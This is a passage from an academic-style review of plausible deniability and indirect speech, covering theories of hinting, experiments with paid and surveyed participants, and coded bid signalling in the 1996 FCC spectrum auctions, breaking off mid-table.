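One reply is that an honest officer has to convince other people. Even an officer with no doubts about Bassa may expect a jury to acquit him, because the jurors must be sure beyond reasonable doubt and were not at the roadside to hear Bassa's tone of voice. The hint can therefore be perfectly clear to the officer and still protect the driver, which answers the objection as far as it goes. But a good recording, or a jury familiar with such hints, would weaken the protection.

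Indirect wording may protect drivers less legally than they hope. Camp points out in *Just saying, just kidding* that American prosecutors in bribery cases must show a clear agreement to exchange a favour for a reward, but that the agreement can be entirely implicit. Courts may infer it from the circumstances.

Peet argues that blame requires knowledge, even outside court, so strong suspicion is not enough. Suppose 1,000 people attend a rodeo and only ten bought tickets. Any one spectator, say Mickaël, is 99 percent likely to have sneaked in, but most people think it would be wrong to convict him on that figure alone, because he could easily be one of the ten. Peet thinks Bassa's officer is in a similar position. A few drivers are naive enough to believe they can pay a fine at the roadside, and the officer, who has never met Bassa, can't rule out that he is one of them. The officer can therefore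 be almost certain that Bassa was offering a bribe without *knowing* it.

Other responses require less. A corrupt officer can say that they might work something out, and an honest one can warn Bassa about the penalties for bribery. This gives a reason for Lee and Pinker's two thresholds, because the ally can act on a high probability and a fair-minded opponent can't. But it protects Bassa only from people who are reluctant to blame the innocent. The rodeo would not stop a secret police force that would rather arrest ten naive motorists than miss one briber. Bassa would also be at risk with an officer who already knew that he understood how fines work.

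Even an unscrupulous opponent may worry about the consequences of a mistake. Lee and Pinker mention lawsuits for wrongful arrest and extra paperwork, and a head waiter who accuses an innocent diner may lose the business of everyone who overhears. Their model leaves out the officer's gains and losses, which can be added as follows. If an officer gains *G* by acting correctly and loses *L* by acting wrongly, the officer should act only when the probability of being right is above *L* ÷ (*G* + *L*). A threshold of 80 percent therefore means that the loss from a mistake is four times the gain from a success, and a threshold of 99 percent means that it is 99 times the gain. Extra paperwork is unlikely to be that large a loss, though an officer who also expects many justified arrests to end in acquittal would hesitate with a smaller penalty.

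Camp describes another problem for accusers, even when they are right. Somebody who objects to a hint has to spell it out, and the speaker can then answer, "You said it, not me," as if the accuser had brought up the ugly idea. When Donald Trump was asked in 2015 about his remark on the journalist Megyn Kelly, he replied that only a deviant would think he had meant what people took him to mean.

### Knowledge that people can't share

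People hint even when the stakes are private and there is not much doubt about what they mean. Concerns about proof or mistakes don't explain this. Suppose a man invites his date upstairs to see his etchings, and she says she is tired. They can stay friends. If he had openly proposed sex and she had openly refused, staying friends would be harder, even though both would know the same facts.

Lee and Pinker suggest that when a man only hints at a proposal to a woman, the proposal doesn't become common knowledge. She is fairly sure what he meant, but less sure that he knows she understood, and he may wonder whether she thinks he missed her refusal. If each step is 90 percent certain given the ones before it, confidence in the whole chain falls to 81 percent after two steps and 59 percent after five. If he proposes openly, every step is close to 100 percent certain. In the story of the emperor's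 new clothes, the crowd can already see that the emperor is naked, but once the boy says so, they all know that everyone else sees it too, and they can laugh together.

Lee and Pinker add that people need a point at which to switch from treating a relationship as one type to treating it as another. They have to choose the same point without discussing it, much as two people haggling over a price often settle halfway. Complete certainty is an obvious choice. If friends keep treating each other as friends until a proposal is beyond all doubt, a hint that is 99 percent clear doesn't change how they treat each other, so denial only has to be possible, even if it isn't plausible.

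Unlike an open proposal, a hint may also lose force as it passes from person to person, because people who hear it secondhand miss the look and the pause that gave it its meaning. This would protect an ally as well as the speaker. In the film *Schindler's List*, an SS commandant says that he is not accepting the diamonds on his table, only that he is uncomfortable with them lying there, and then puts them in his pocket. He knows what Schindler wants, and his words are for people who might ask about it later. The evidence on gossip does not fully fit the theory, since Lee and Pinker's own survey participants expected a friend who later heard about a sexual hint to be more certain of its meaning than the woman who received it.

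A lack of common knowledge protects a speaker from someone who would rather not react. In the example, the hint lets the woman keep her friend, which is what she wants. But an honest officer who wants to make an arrest can do so whether or not the driver knows that the officer knows. Common knowledge does matter when an opponent needs help to act. A subject who laughs at the emperor is in trouble unless the crowd laughs too, so each subject cares what the others know.

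### Norms against saying what everyone knows

Sometimes what a speaker meant is common knowledge in a group, and the group still ignores it. Berstler's *Non-Epistemic Deniability* traces this to social norms that forbid people to acknowledge certain things. In one example, Lucy and Michael are feuding colleagues on a university hiring committee. Lucy says that of course Michael wouldn't like this candidate, and everyone understands her to mean that he is too narrow-minded. Michael replies that he doesn't share her deep appreciation for contemporary metaphysics, meaning that she only wants someone from her own field.

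Berstler calls this *two-tracking*. The group has an official track for courteous, open speech and an unofficial one for hostility, and members must not bring what happens on the unofficial track into the official one. Michael would break this rule if he said he was hurt to be called narrow-minded, though he could have said so if Lucy had insulted him openly. He and everyone else know what she meant, but her choice of the unofficial track limits how he can answer.

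In MIT News' *Why bother with plausible deniability?*, Berstler compares this arrangement to the proxy battles of the Cold War, which let rivals attack each other while showing that they didn't intend to go further. Berstler advises someone in Michael's position to become good at replying in kind.

An open secret can restrict people even more. Suppose it is common knowledge in an office that Mark and Coraline are having an affair, but nobody may mention it or admit that people know about it. At a meeting, Mark asks how to improve rapport among the staff. Alejandro mutters that the office needs fewer extracurricular activities, not more, and a few people snicker. The silence that usually protects Mark now prevents him from objecting. He can't call the remark unprofessional, or even a ridiculous accusation, because he would then be admitting that it refers to something people recognise.

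This is the most complete answer to the objection about familiar hints, since it works even when the opponent understands everything and knows that everyone else does too. But it works only if the opponent belongs to the group and wants to stay in good standing. Michael, for example, could say what he liked on the day he resigned. A traffic officer has no such relationship with a driver, although Berstler suggests that a restaurant might. If the whole neighbourhood knows that waiters take bribes and nobody may admit it, even an honest waiter can't reply that he doesn't take them.

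### What deniability is

Philosophers disagree about whether these cases have anything in common. Alexander Dinges and Julia Zakkou argued in 2023 that deniability always concerns what the audience is entitled to believe. As Berstler presents their account, a speaker has deniability if a denial would make it unreasonable for the audience to base some response on the accusation. The denial needn't be believable. In an example adapted from Camp, an estate agent tells a Black couple that they might be more comfortable in a historically Black town nearby, then insists that race has nothing to do with it. The couple may find this outrageous and still fall just short of knowing that it is false. If so, they can't properly lodge a complaint about what she meant.

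Peet agrees that deniability is about knowledge but objects to the claim that the denial removes the officer's knowledge. Bassa will deny offering a bribe whether or not he offered one. The officer knows this in advance, so by Bayes' rule the denial should leave the officer's belief unchanged. An officer who knew about the bribe until Bassa denied it could also arrest him before he had a chance to deny it. Peet concludes that the wording must create the doubt from the start.

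Dinges and Zakkou had already raised a worry about views like Peet's. People can deny much of what they say, so if nobody ever knows what a speaker with deniability meant, and if learning from someone's words requires knowing what they meant, people learn far less from each other than they suppose. Peet replies that the second assumption is highly controversial. The objection about expected denials seems more damaging, at least for practised hints like Bassa's. But a denial can still matter when it contains something new, such as an innocent explanation the listener hadn't considered. Mazzarella (2021), in *I didn't mean to suggest anything like that!*, connects deniability with how listeners reconstruct the context of a remark, and *Communication and deniability* makes the related point that some denials are far more credible than others.

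Berstler disagrees with Dinges and Zakkou about norms. They would say either that Michael falls slightly short of knowledge or that Lucy is merely *untouchable*, meaning that it would be unwise for him to respond. Peet gives a clear example of untouchability: a powerful executive makes a lewd remark to an intern, who knows what he meant but can't safely complain. Berstler accepts that this isn't deniability, because it has no regular connection with speaking indirectly. The executive's power might protect him even if he said the same thing outright. Lucy's protection does depend on her wording, so Berstler thinks it counts as deniability.

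In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked a businessman whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and he answered that his company had had one for about six months. This was true, but it falsely suggested that he had never had one himself. The Supreme Court held that a literally true answer was not perjury, so he could not have been convicted of it even if the prosecution had known for certain that he meant to mislead.

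The distinction matters because new evidence can remove protection that rests on doubt, while protection that rests on a norm is vulnerable to an outsider who does not follow it. If the officer found a text message in which Bassa planned the bribe, Bassa would lose his deniability. If the committee found a similar message from Lucy about Michael, it would learn nothing new, and the norm would still protect her.

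### When a hint counts as a statement

The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker has argued that listeners can never hold a speaker responsible for an insinuation, because its meaning depends on private intentions that nobody can check. Camp thinks this gives speakers too much room for denial. On Camp's view, a speaker can deny a meaning only if the words have another reasonable interpretation that would make them a sensible thing to say in that conversation. If every reasonable interpretation carries the same objectionable commitment, the speaker is responsible for it, whatever they claim to have been thinking.

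The speaker therefore needs two contexts: the real one, in which the ally understands the hint, and an imaginary one, in which the words are innocent. People who were present know which context was real but may struggle to prove it. Their knowledge of tone, gesture and history works like a weak shared secret against a later audience, but not against an opponent who was in the same room.

Camp's main example is a private meeting at which President Trump told the FBI director, James Comey, that he hoped Comey could see his way clear to "letting Flynn go". Comey took this as an instruction to drop an investigation. He replied only that Flynn was a good guy, and later said this was a way of not agreeing. At a Senate hearing, Senator James Risch pointed out that the president had said "I hope" and had not given an order. Comey agreed that those were the words, but said he had been alone with the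 president, who was telling him what he wanted.

Risch's argument has failed in other settings. In 1995 the US National Labor Relations Board ruled on a supervisor's remark to an employee, made when the two were alone in the supervisor's office, that he hoped the employee would not continue to be "an agitator". Given the setting, the Board found the remark unlawfully coercive. Claiming to have been joking doesn't always work either. An Illinois court ruled in 1894 that a man who gives a sensible listener good reason to think him serious can't escape by saying afterwards that he was "codding".

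Camp's standard fits the law better than Fricker's, but it also helps explain why hints so often succeed in ordinary life. One innocent reading is enough to protect the speaker, and friends and voters have no agreed procedure for deciding which readings are reasonable, so they let the hint pass even when they doubt the denial.

### Choosing the meaning afterwards

Bassa knows what he means when he speaks, but *Manipulative underspecification* (2025), a paper in the *Philosophical Review*, describes speakers who have not decided what they mean. In what the paper calls *pied piping*, a speaker says something with several possible meanings, waits for the reaction, and then commits to whichever meaning suits that reaction. The speaker needs plausible deniability for the meanings that listeners dislike and "plausible assertability" for the one they receive well, so that it can pass for what the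 speaker meant all along. The aim may be to avoid a conflict, create an appearance of agreement or gain status.

Suppose a new employee wants to agree with the manager about the office's old filing system, but doesn't know whether the manager loves or hates it. Agreeing has a payoff of 10 for the employee, and disagreeing has a payoff of −10. If both attitudes are equally likely, giving a clear opinion has an average payoff of 0. The employee could instead say that the system was "quite something", watch the manager's face, and then agree. This has a payoff of 10 if the manager doesn't notice the trick. If the payoff is −10 when the manager does notice, the trick is still better than a clear opinion as long as the chance of being noticed is below one half.

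In signalling theory this is called pooling, and a manager who understood the tactic would learn nothing from the remark. Instead, the employee gets information from the manager. The driver with the bribe had to choose words without knowing which kind of officer was listening, but a pied piper finds out what kind of listener it is before committing to anything.

Such a speaker can also settle on one meaning and later claim another. In August 2016 Trump called Barack Obama the founder of ISIS. An interviewer offered him a milder reading, that Obama had created the vacuum in which the group grew, but Trump insisted that he meant what he had said. When critics pointed out that the claim was false, he said that he had been sarcastic. As Camp observes of similar claims, nobody can directly disprove what a speaker says about his own past intentions. But Trump's rejection of the milder reading had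 made his later explanation harder to believe.

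## Experiments with people

Outside a laboratory, researchers can rarely find out what a sender knew, what the sender said and what each listener did as a result. Experimenters can record all three, but each design has a drawback. If they pay people according to a payoff table, everybody's interests are clear, but the players can usually say only one of two words. If they let people talk freely, they can develop real codes, but it is less clear what the speakers stand to gain. Questionnaires can cover bribes and threats that nobody could stage, but they record only what people think they or others would do.

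### Paying students to be allies and opponents

Battaglini and Makarov had 48 Princeton students play Farrell and Gibbons's game in four sessions of 12. In each round, a computer tossed a fair coin and showed the result to the sender, who announced "Heads" or "Tails" and was free to lie. Each listener then chose one of two actions. Students got a dollar for every 25 points and earned $25 to $33 in total, including $10 for turning up.

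Each session had 18 private rounds, in which each sender had one listener, and then 20 public rounds, in which two listeners received the same message. The computer assigned new groups and roles every round, so nobody could build a reputation or develop a code with a partner.

The next table covers the private games. "Truth" is how often the message matched the coin, and "trust" is how often the listener acted as if it did. Both should be 100 percent where honesty is an equilibrium. In the other games the benchmark is 50 percent, because a sender who always says "Tails", for example, is right half the time.

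| Listener | Sender's gain if the listener is right (heads, tails) | Predicted | Truth | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally worth 10 | 10, 10 | 100% | 97% | 97% |
| Ally worth 25 | 25, 25 | 100% | 96% | 97% |
| Opponent worth 15 | −15, −15 | 50% | 72% | 56% |
| Opponent worth 20 | −20, −20 | 50% | 63% | 57% |
| Listener the sender wants to bet on tails | −10, 20 | 50% | 43% | 81% |
| Listener the sender wants to bet on heads | 20, −10 | 50% | 63% | 85% |

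Students were almost always honest with allies, but they also told opponents the truth more often than the theory predicts. Opponents gained little from this honesty because they acted on the message only slightly more than half the time. These averages imply that an opponent worth 15 chose correctly about 52 percent of the time. Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang had also found more truth-telling than the theory predicts in a 2006 experiment with one listener.

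Listeners were much too trusting when the sender wanted the same action whatever the coin showed. Battaglini and Makarov suggest that this conflict is harder to notice because it exists for only one of the coin's two results. Some senders may also have looked only at the payoffs for heads, which would explain why they were less truthful in the game where the conflict was in those payoffs.

### What a second listener changed

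Each public game joined two of the private games together, which made it possible to measure the effect of adding a listener.

| Case | First listener | Second listener | Predicted | Truth | First listener's trust | Second listener's trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | Ally worth 10 | Ally worth 25 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 97% |
| One-sided discipline | Ally worth 25 | Opponent worth 15 | 100% | 92% | 97% | 17% |
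| Subversion | Ally worth 10 | Opponent worth 15 | 50% | 80% | 22% | 69% |
| Mutual discipline | Should bet on tails | Should bet on heads | 100% | 94% | 95% | 92% |
| No communication | Opponent worth 15 | Opponent worth 20 | 50% | 56% | 55% | 70% |

(In the row for mutual discipline, "should" means what the sender wants.)

Battaglini and Makarov report that senders behaved as predicted in all ten comparisons between a public game and one of its two private parts. Four of these are demanding tests because the theory predicts a change. Two of the four come from mutual discipline, the clearest success, where truth-telling rose from 43 and 63 percent in the private games to 94 percent in the public game. In the other two, truth-telling rose from 72 to 92 percent when an ally worth 25 joined an opponent, and fell from 97 to 80 percent when an opponent joined an ally worth 10.

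In the other six comparisons, the theory predicts no change, and a prediction counts as correct if the difference is not statistically significant. This is a weaker test because, with only 64 to 72 messages per game, it could miss a moderate effect. One of these differences was a fall of 16 percentage points.

Subversion was also far from complete. The opponent's presence should have made the sender's messages uninformative, yet four in five were still true. A sender who misled both listeners gained only 5 points (20 cents), which may not have been enough to overcome a reluctance to lie.

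Listeners behaved as predicted in eight of the ten comparisons. In one of the other two, under mutual discipline, the trust of the listener whom the sender wanted to bet on heads rose from 85 to 92 percent, too small a rise to be significant. In the other, the opponent should have trusted the message more in public, because the sender has to be honest when a more important ally is listening. Instead, the opponent's trust fell from 56 percent in private to 17 percent in public.

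Battaglini and Makarov suggest that these opponents thought only about their own relationship with the sender and overlooked the ally. This would explain why trust did not rise, but not why it fell so far below the rate in private. An opponent who trusts 17 percent of messages is usually doing the opposite of what the sender recommends, rather than ignoring the messages.

As a result, the ally learned far more than the opponent from the same words. Listeners could not tell true messages from false ones, so multiplying the averages gives a rough estimate of how often each was right, about 90 percent for the ally and 22 percent for the opponent. The sender earned about 34 of a possible 40 points, compared with 25 in the honest equilibrium. The sender used no code and hid nothing, but the opponent was too suspicious to use a message that was nearly always true.

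But suspicion did not always help the sender's side. Under subversion, the ally trusted only 22 percent of messages, although 80 percent were true. By the same rough calculation, the ally was right about a third of the time and the opponent about 61 percent. The theory predicts that an ally will ignore such messages, but here the ally usually assumed the opposite of the message was true. Battaglini and Makarov still count the ally's loss of trust as a success for the theory because it goes in the predicted direction.

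Experience seems to have reduced some of these errors. There was no significant learning in the private games, but in the public ones, listeners improved most where their own relationship with the sender pointed to the wrong answer. Battaglini and Makarov's estimates imply that, under the two kinds of discipline, the second listener's error rate fell from about 61 percent in the first public round to about 27 percent in the last. An advantage that depends on a confused opponent may therefore not last. The exact trend is uncertain, partly because the regression uses 960 observations for each role from only 320 groups, which probably makes the estimates look more precise than they are.

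In the regressions, people also appear to make more mistakes when there is a conflict of interest, probably because of how Battaglini and Makarov measured mistakes. Where the theory predicts a fifty-fifty choice, any single decision is half a unit away from the prediction, however sensibly the player behaves.

Individual records confirm that the public games were harder. In the private games, 75 percent of students followed the predicted pattern as senders, telling the truth at least 80 percent of the time when interests agreed and mixing truth with lies when they conflicted. In the public games, 42 percent did so, while 38 percent were mostly truthful whether or not interests agreed. As second listeners, only one student in eight behaved as predicted.

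### Conspiring in front of a cop

Players who can only choose between "Heads" and "Tails" cannot hint. *What happens in vagueness* (2025) reports two experiments that add vague language to a game played for money. A "schemer" and an "accomplice" can take money from a third player, the "mark", if they coordinate, and sometimes a "cop" is watching. In this report's terms, the schemer is the sender, the accomplice is a possible ally, and the cop is the opponent.

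In the first experiment, the schemer could send the accomplice a ready-made vague message, "Some things are better left unsaid." Schemers were more likely to send it when the cop was watching, and it usually persuaded the accomplice to join in. In the second experiment, schemers wrote their own messages. They again wrote more vaguely when the cop was watching, and accomplices tended to understand and cooperate.

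People choosing from a menu that includes an open proposal and an odd remark about silence may guess what the odd remark is for. The free-writing experiment makes it less likely that the menu caused the vagueness, because schemers also became vaguer in their own words. The change came when the cop appeared, which suggests strategy and not just a general dislike of proposing theft openly.

The accomplice needed no secret knowledge to understand the message. "Some things are better left unsaid" doesn't mention taking money, but an accomplice who knows that a profitable plan is available can work out what the schemer means, and so can a cop who knows the rules. The accomplice's advantage must therefore be the one in Lee and Pinker's model, where an ally needs less certainty to act than an opponent does.

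Accomplices were willing to join, which suggests that vagueness did little to obscure the message. Finding out whether it protected anyone requires comparing how often cops punish vague messages and open ones. Schemers who become vaguer in front of the cop act as if cops will be more lenient towards a hint.

### Friends talking in front of a stranger

Clark and Schaefer (1987), in *Concealing one's meaning from overhearers*, studied partners with a shared past who tried to refer to things in ways that an overhearer would not understand. This work is part of a larger body of research on how people in conversation establish what they are talking about. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), in *Coordinating beliefs in conversation*, describe how a speaker tries to add each remark to the pair's *common ground*, the information that both treat as shared.

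Speakers can use common ground to convey something to a friend while hiding it from a stranger who is listening. Suppose two friends once got locked in a museum overnight, and one of them now wants to identify that building in front of a stranger. "The place where we missed your birthday" tells the friend which building it is. The stranger hears every word and learns that something happened on a birthday, but cannot tell which building the speaker means. The speaker has invented this code on the spot, without prior agreement, trusting the friend to recognise the event.

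A memory that two friends share can serve as a secret key, like those cryptographers use, but it is less reliable. A random key is equally likely to take any value, whereas a stranger who knows a little about the friends can make good guesses about their past. A mutual acquaintance might understand the message at once. Reusing a memory is risky, as it is with any key. If the friend receiving the message is puzzled and asks for another clue, the stranger hears that clue too.

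Of these designs, only free conversation allows such a key to appear. Battaglini and Makarov deliberately prevented one by limiting senders to two messages and changing their partners every round. Partners in a concealment task, though, hide their meaning because they are told to. Their success would show that people can build codes out of shared experience, but not when they would find it worthwhile or whether an overhearer with money at stake would try harder to break the code.

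### Choosing words for a bribe

Lee and Pinker used questionnaires to test their theory that people hint when they do not know whether the listener is an ally or an opponent. In the first questionnaire, 114 people recruited online read about a sexual advance, a bribe, a threat and a request for help at work. For each, they chose the wording closest to what the speaker would say, from options ranging from blunt to very indirect.

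| Request | Share choosing an indirect wording |
|---|---|
| A man wants to sleep with a colleague after dinner | 91% |
| A professor threatens a student's scholarship | 86% |
| A driver wants to bribe a police officer | 58% |
| A new employee wants help with a report | 21% to 34% |

The request for help came in eight versions, which varied the helper's rank, how well the two people knew each other and how much time the task would take. In every version, the most popular wording apologized but asked openly. Its share rose from 34 percent in the easiest case to 60 percent in the hardest, where the helper was a superior whom the employee hardly knew and the task would take more than three hours. People apologized more when the imposition was bigger, but they did not switch to hinting.

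This supports the claim that hinting is more than extreme politeness, but it does not show why people hint, because the situations differ in other ways too. Bribing an officer, unlike asking for help with statistics, is a crime, so people may have hinted out of shame rather than because they were unsure of the listener.

The second questionnaire came closer to the model by varying the odds that a police officer was honest. Lee and Pinker asked Harvard students to imagine driving through a corrupt former Soviet republic where police stopped them eight times. Lee and Pinker also varied the cost of a ticket compared with a bribe and with the penalty for bribery. At each stop, the students divided 100 points among four remarks, which ranged from a promise that the driver had learned a lesson to an open offer of fifty dollars.

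The 23 students who gave usable answers chose vaguer remarks as the share of honest officers rose, and more open ones when a ticket was more expensive. They also expected honest officers to be less likely to arrest a driver for a hint than corrupt officers were to accept it, and the model depends on this difference. Their answers don't show whether real officers behave this way.

The students did not follow the model when every officer was corrupt. An open offer then carried no risk of arrest, so they should have put all their points on it, but many stayed fairly vague. Carelessness does not explain this, because their answers clustered much more tightly at the vague end when every officer was honest. Lee and Pinker suggest that drivers find it embarrassing to treat someone with authority over them as a trading partner.

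In a pilot test, people tended to choose the vaguest remark whatever the odds, so Lee and Pinker added that the driver had met the officer off duty in a bar the night before, to make openness easier. The students also did four practice encounters in which they lost imaginary money for failed bribes. The practice used different wordings, but it may have taught them to think in terms of the model's payoffs.

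### How sure is sure

Lee and Pinker's third questionnaire tested their idea that people treat an open proposal as different in kind from even the most obvious hint. They asked 31 Harvard students to estimate how certain each character would be of what the other meant. All but one said an officer would be 100 percent certain about an open offer of fifty dollars. For a thinly veiled offer, the most common answer was 99 percent.

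The form may have encouraged this pattern, because it offered 99 percent ("virtually certain") and 100 percent ("absolutely certain") as separate answers. A student who felt any difference between the two remarks could easily mark it. The result shows that people distinguish a hint from an open statement, but it does not show how much a single percentage point affects what they do.

The students also judged whether the driver knew that the officer understood, whether the officer knew that the driver knew this, and so on. With a hint, certainty fell at each step, and it fell faster for vaguer hints. Part of this fall was inevitable, because Lee and Pinker multiplied the answers together. The result for the open offer is more informative. Certainty stayed close to 100 percent throughout, even though the questions became just as hard to follow, which fits the theory that plain speech creates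 common knowledge.

A hint should also do less damage if it fails. The students expected the man and woman in the dinner story to resume their friendship more easily after a vaguer advance. In a follow-up, 83 people recruited online judged how the woman would react if she was attracted to the man and if she was offended. For every indirect wording, they thought she was more likely to accept if attracted than to rebuff him openly if offended. So the difference that protects the driver from an honest officer also appears where there is no court or fine.

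### Hints and the speaker's conscience

Speakers may also use hints to hide something from themselves. Chakroff, Thomas and colleagues (2015), in *An Indecent Proposal*, asked 155 people about four improper requests, such as offering a head waiter a bribe. Each request had a direct and an indirect version. In the bribery example, the diner asked either whether he could pay to be seated early or whether there was any chance of great service that night. Some participants imagined making the requests themselves, while others imagined a stranger making them.

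People said that both they and strangers would be more likely to use the indirect version of the request. They thought it would give the speaker a better chance of avoiding blame if caught, as Lee and Pinker's theory predicts, but they also judged it more morally acceptable. Moral acceptability was the stronger predictor of what people said they would do themselves, with a standardised coefficient of 0.62, compared with 0.20 for avoiding blame. For strangers, avoiding blame was the stronger predictor, at 0.38 compared with 0.24 for moral acceptability.

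Chakroff and colleagues found that the differences remained after they allowed for how sure each participant was that the request was an attempted bribe. This check was needed because a diner who asks for great service may mean nothing more than that, and participants were less sure that the indirect request was a bribe. The differences could otherwise have been due to the indirect request being a milder act.

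In another study, only the description of the act changed. The 118 participants first read a neutral account of an unethical act, such as glancing at somebody else's test answers and then changing one's own. They then answered a question that used either "to check your answers" or "to cheat on the test" for this act. People rated the act as more acceptable under the gentler description, and said that they and others would be slightly more likely to do it.

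The participants were answering questions about imaginary situations, and they may not know or admit how much the fear of being caught affects them. The correlations also cannot show that feeling better about a request causes people to make it. But if Chakroff and colleagues are right, they help explain why students hinted to officers who were certain to take the bribe. Hinting may spare speakers from feeling like criminals even when they have no opponent to guard against.

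### When the listener's opinion is unknown

*The alignment model of indirect communication* (Achimova, Franke and Butz, 2025) gives the example of a speaker who does not know whether a listener is a political ally or opponent, and so may call an election result "interesting" instead of "amazing". The neutral word avoids an argument until the speaker knows more.

The model builds on the Rational Speech Act framework, in which a speaker chooses the words that best serve their goals, and a listener infers from those words what the speaker probably meant. Achimova and colleagues add a goal of avoiding apparent disagreement. They also model another turn of the conversation, so that the speaker can learn about the listener's opinion from the reply.

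For example, suppose the speaker is pleased with the result and thinks there is an even chance that the listener is too. If 90 percent of pleased listeners would respond warmly to "interesting", but only 30 percent of displeased ones would, a warm reply raises the chance that the listener is pleased from 50 to 75 percent (0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.15)). The speaker can then risk saying "amazing". But a listener who is also being careful will reply "very interesting, yes" whatever they think, so neither learns anything.

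## Coded messages in markets and politics

Senders in real markets and elections have far more at stake than people in experiments, and they can invent codes no experimenter would have thought of. Some of the best evidence comes from an auction of radio licences, where the seller published every bid.

### Licence numbers in the last digits

In August 1996 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) began auctioning licences for mobile phone services. It had divided the country into 493 numbered markets and was selling three licences in each, called D, E and F. In *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, Cramton and Schwartz (1999) explain how the rules made signalling easy. Bidding took place in rounds, and every licence stayed open until a round passed without a new bid on any of them. After each round, the FCC published every bid and the bidder's name. Bids often ran into the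 millions, but companies could choose them to the dollar, so they could put whatever they liked in the last three digits at almost no cost.

Some companies included a market number in their bids. US West and McLeod were both bidding for the D licence in Rochester, Minnesota (market 378). McLeod also held the highest bids for licences in several Iowa markets, including Waterloo and Marshalltown.

| Round | Bidder | Market | Bid |
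|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | US West | Rochester | $875,000 |
| 59 | US West | Waterloo | $313,378 |
| 60 | McLeod | Waterloo | $345,000 |
| 62 | McLeod | Rochester | $963,000 |
| 64 | US West | Marshalltown | $62,378 |
| 64 | US West | Rochester | $1,059,000 |
| 65 | McLeod | Marshalltown | $69,000 |

McLeod had bid $287,000 for Waterloo in round 24, and nobody had challenged it since. McLeod had to bid $58,000 more to get the licence back. Cramton and Schwartz interpreted the 378 as US West's way of telling McLeod that it was being punished for bidding on Rochester. US West challenged McLeod in five Iowa markets, and McLeod did not bid on Rochester after round 64. US West won Rochester for $1,059,000.

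The digits were cheap talk, but the bids were not, because a company that made the highest bid might have to pay it. A company could punish a rival by bidding on its licence and use the digits to tell the rival why. The explanation was useful because a company might bid on a rival's licence for many purposes, as the Department of Justice pointed out in *United States v. Omnipoint Corp* (1998). It might want the licence, think it was underpriced, or need to stay active enough to keep its right to bid later.

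McLeod and US West were rivals for the Rochester licence, and were allies only in that both would save money if each stopped bidding on licences the other wanted more. Their opponent was the FCC, which was selling the licences on the public's behalf and would lose what the two companies saved.

The FCC could read the code, since it had assigned the market numbers itself. US West could hardly have hidden it, because it had no agreed key with McLeod and the threat would work only if McLeod could read it. McLeod, as the ally, had the advantage of being able to act on the message by dropping out. The FCC had committed itself to selling each licence to the highest bidder, so it could only punish the bidders afterwards.

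### Why punishment was difficult

The clearest evidence of intent concerns Mercury, a company that wanted the F licence in Lubbock, Texas (market 264). The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, set out the facts in *High Plains Wireless, L.P. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2002). A rival, High Plains, was bidding for both Lubbock and Amarillo (market 13). Mercury bid $1,375,013 for Lubbock, ending the bid with Amarillo's market number. When High Plains bid for Lubbock again, Mercury bid $1,615,264 for Amarillo, ending that bid with Lubbock's number.

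High Plains understood the message and stopped bidding for Lubbock, but it also asked the FCC to disqualify Mercury. The executive who had planned Mercury's bids later admitted to investigators that they were threats.

The FCC prohibited bidders from "disclosing in any manner" their bids or bidding strategies to one another, and it fined Mercury $650,000, or $50,000 for each signal. Mercury did not deny what the digits meant. According to RCR Wireless News' *Mercury to Fight $650,000 Fine From FCC in Bid-Signaling Case*, the company called them "gamesmanship", and its lawyer said he had a list of other bidders who had done the same. He also said that if the rule were read literally, every public bid would break it.

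That last argument was good. The FCC had chosen open bidding partly so that companies could learn from each other's bids, and had not foreseen that they might use the bids to collude. When High Plains first complained, FCC staff said they had not decided whether the practice was illegal. The FCC eventually cancelled the fine because its rule had not given Mercury clear notice. The appeals court thought the rule probably covered Mercury's conduct but found the FCC's decision reasonable, and Mercury kept the Lubbock licence.

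A private conversation would have been riskier for Mercury. The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (1998) proposed to fine US West $1.2 million for discussing its bidding strategy with a competitor during the same auction, which the rule plainly covered. Mercury's protection differed from that of a driver who hints at a bribe, because everyone agreed on what Mercury had meant and the doubt was about whether the law forbade it. A clearer rule would remove this kind of protection.

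The Department of Justice went further than the FCC and sued Mercury and two other companies under antitrust law. Its case against one of them, Omnipoint, concerned the F licence in Toledo, Ohio, whose market number was 444. Omnipoint and NextWave had been outbidding each other there. In round 170 Omnipoint bid $513,444 for Lancaster, Pennsylvania, and $67,444 for Salisbury, Maryland, two places that fitted well with licences NextWave already held. Omnipoint withdrew both bids in the same round, then made slightly lower ones that also ended in 444. NextWave outbid it in both places and stopped bidding for Toledo, and Omnipoint left Lancaster and Salisbury alone. The Department alleged that this was an agreement, and that NextWave would otherwise have paid more for Toledo than Omnipoint did.

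All three companies settled in November 1998 without admitting anything. They promised not to use such codes again but paid no damages, because the Department did not think a trial was worth the cost and the risk of losing. Omnipoint's spokesman said in the Los Angeles Times' *3 Wireless Firms Settle Bid-Rigging Suits* that nobody in the industry thought the practice was collusive or illegal. He called it a negotiating tactic that in some ways made the auction more competitive. Punishing bids did raise the prices of the licences they targeted, a public gain that Cramton and Schwartz put at about $5.5 million, but bidders used them to end the competition for other licences.

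### What the signals were worth

Cramton and Schwartz, who had advised the Department of Justice, searched all 23,157 bids for signs of retaliation and found 37 bouts, some spread over several rounds and markets. In 23 bouts, the bidder put a market number in the digits of its bids, and it won the licence it wanted in 12. In the other 14, the bidder retaliated without a code and won the licence in 7. The success rate was about half either way, which suggests that rivals usually understood the punishment without the code.

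The effect on prices is harder to measure. Cramton and Schwartz first used licence prices in markets without signalling to predict prices in the markets with it. By this method, successful signalling cost the public between $12 million and $18 million, less than 1 percent of the $2 billion that the auction raised. One licence, in Seattle, accounted for more than half of the loss.

They think this figure is misleading, for two reasons. First, bidders made threats where competition was already pushing up the price. In Rochester, for example, the top bid nearly doubled between rounds 46 and 64. If McLeod would otherwise have forced US West to raise its bid by 10 percent twice more, the signals saved US West about $220,000, but the licence still doesn't look cheap. Second, a threat can work without anybody carrying it out. If companies avoided certain licences because they expected retaliation,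 those licences sold cheaply and the records show no signal.

Cramton and Schwartz therefore also compared bidders. Only six of the 153 registered companies signalled regularly, but they won about 40 percent of the spectrum, measured by the number of people it covered. The prices below are in dollars per resident of the licensed area.

| Licences | Six signalling bidders | Other bidders |
|---|---|---|
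| D and E, average price | 2.52 | 4.34 |
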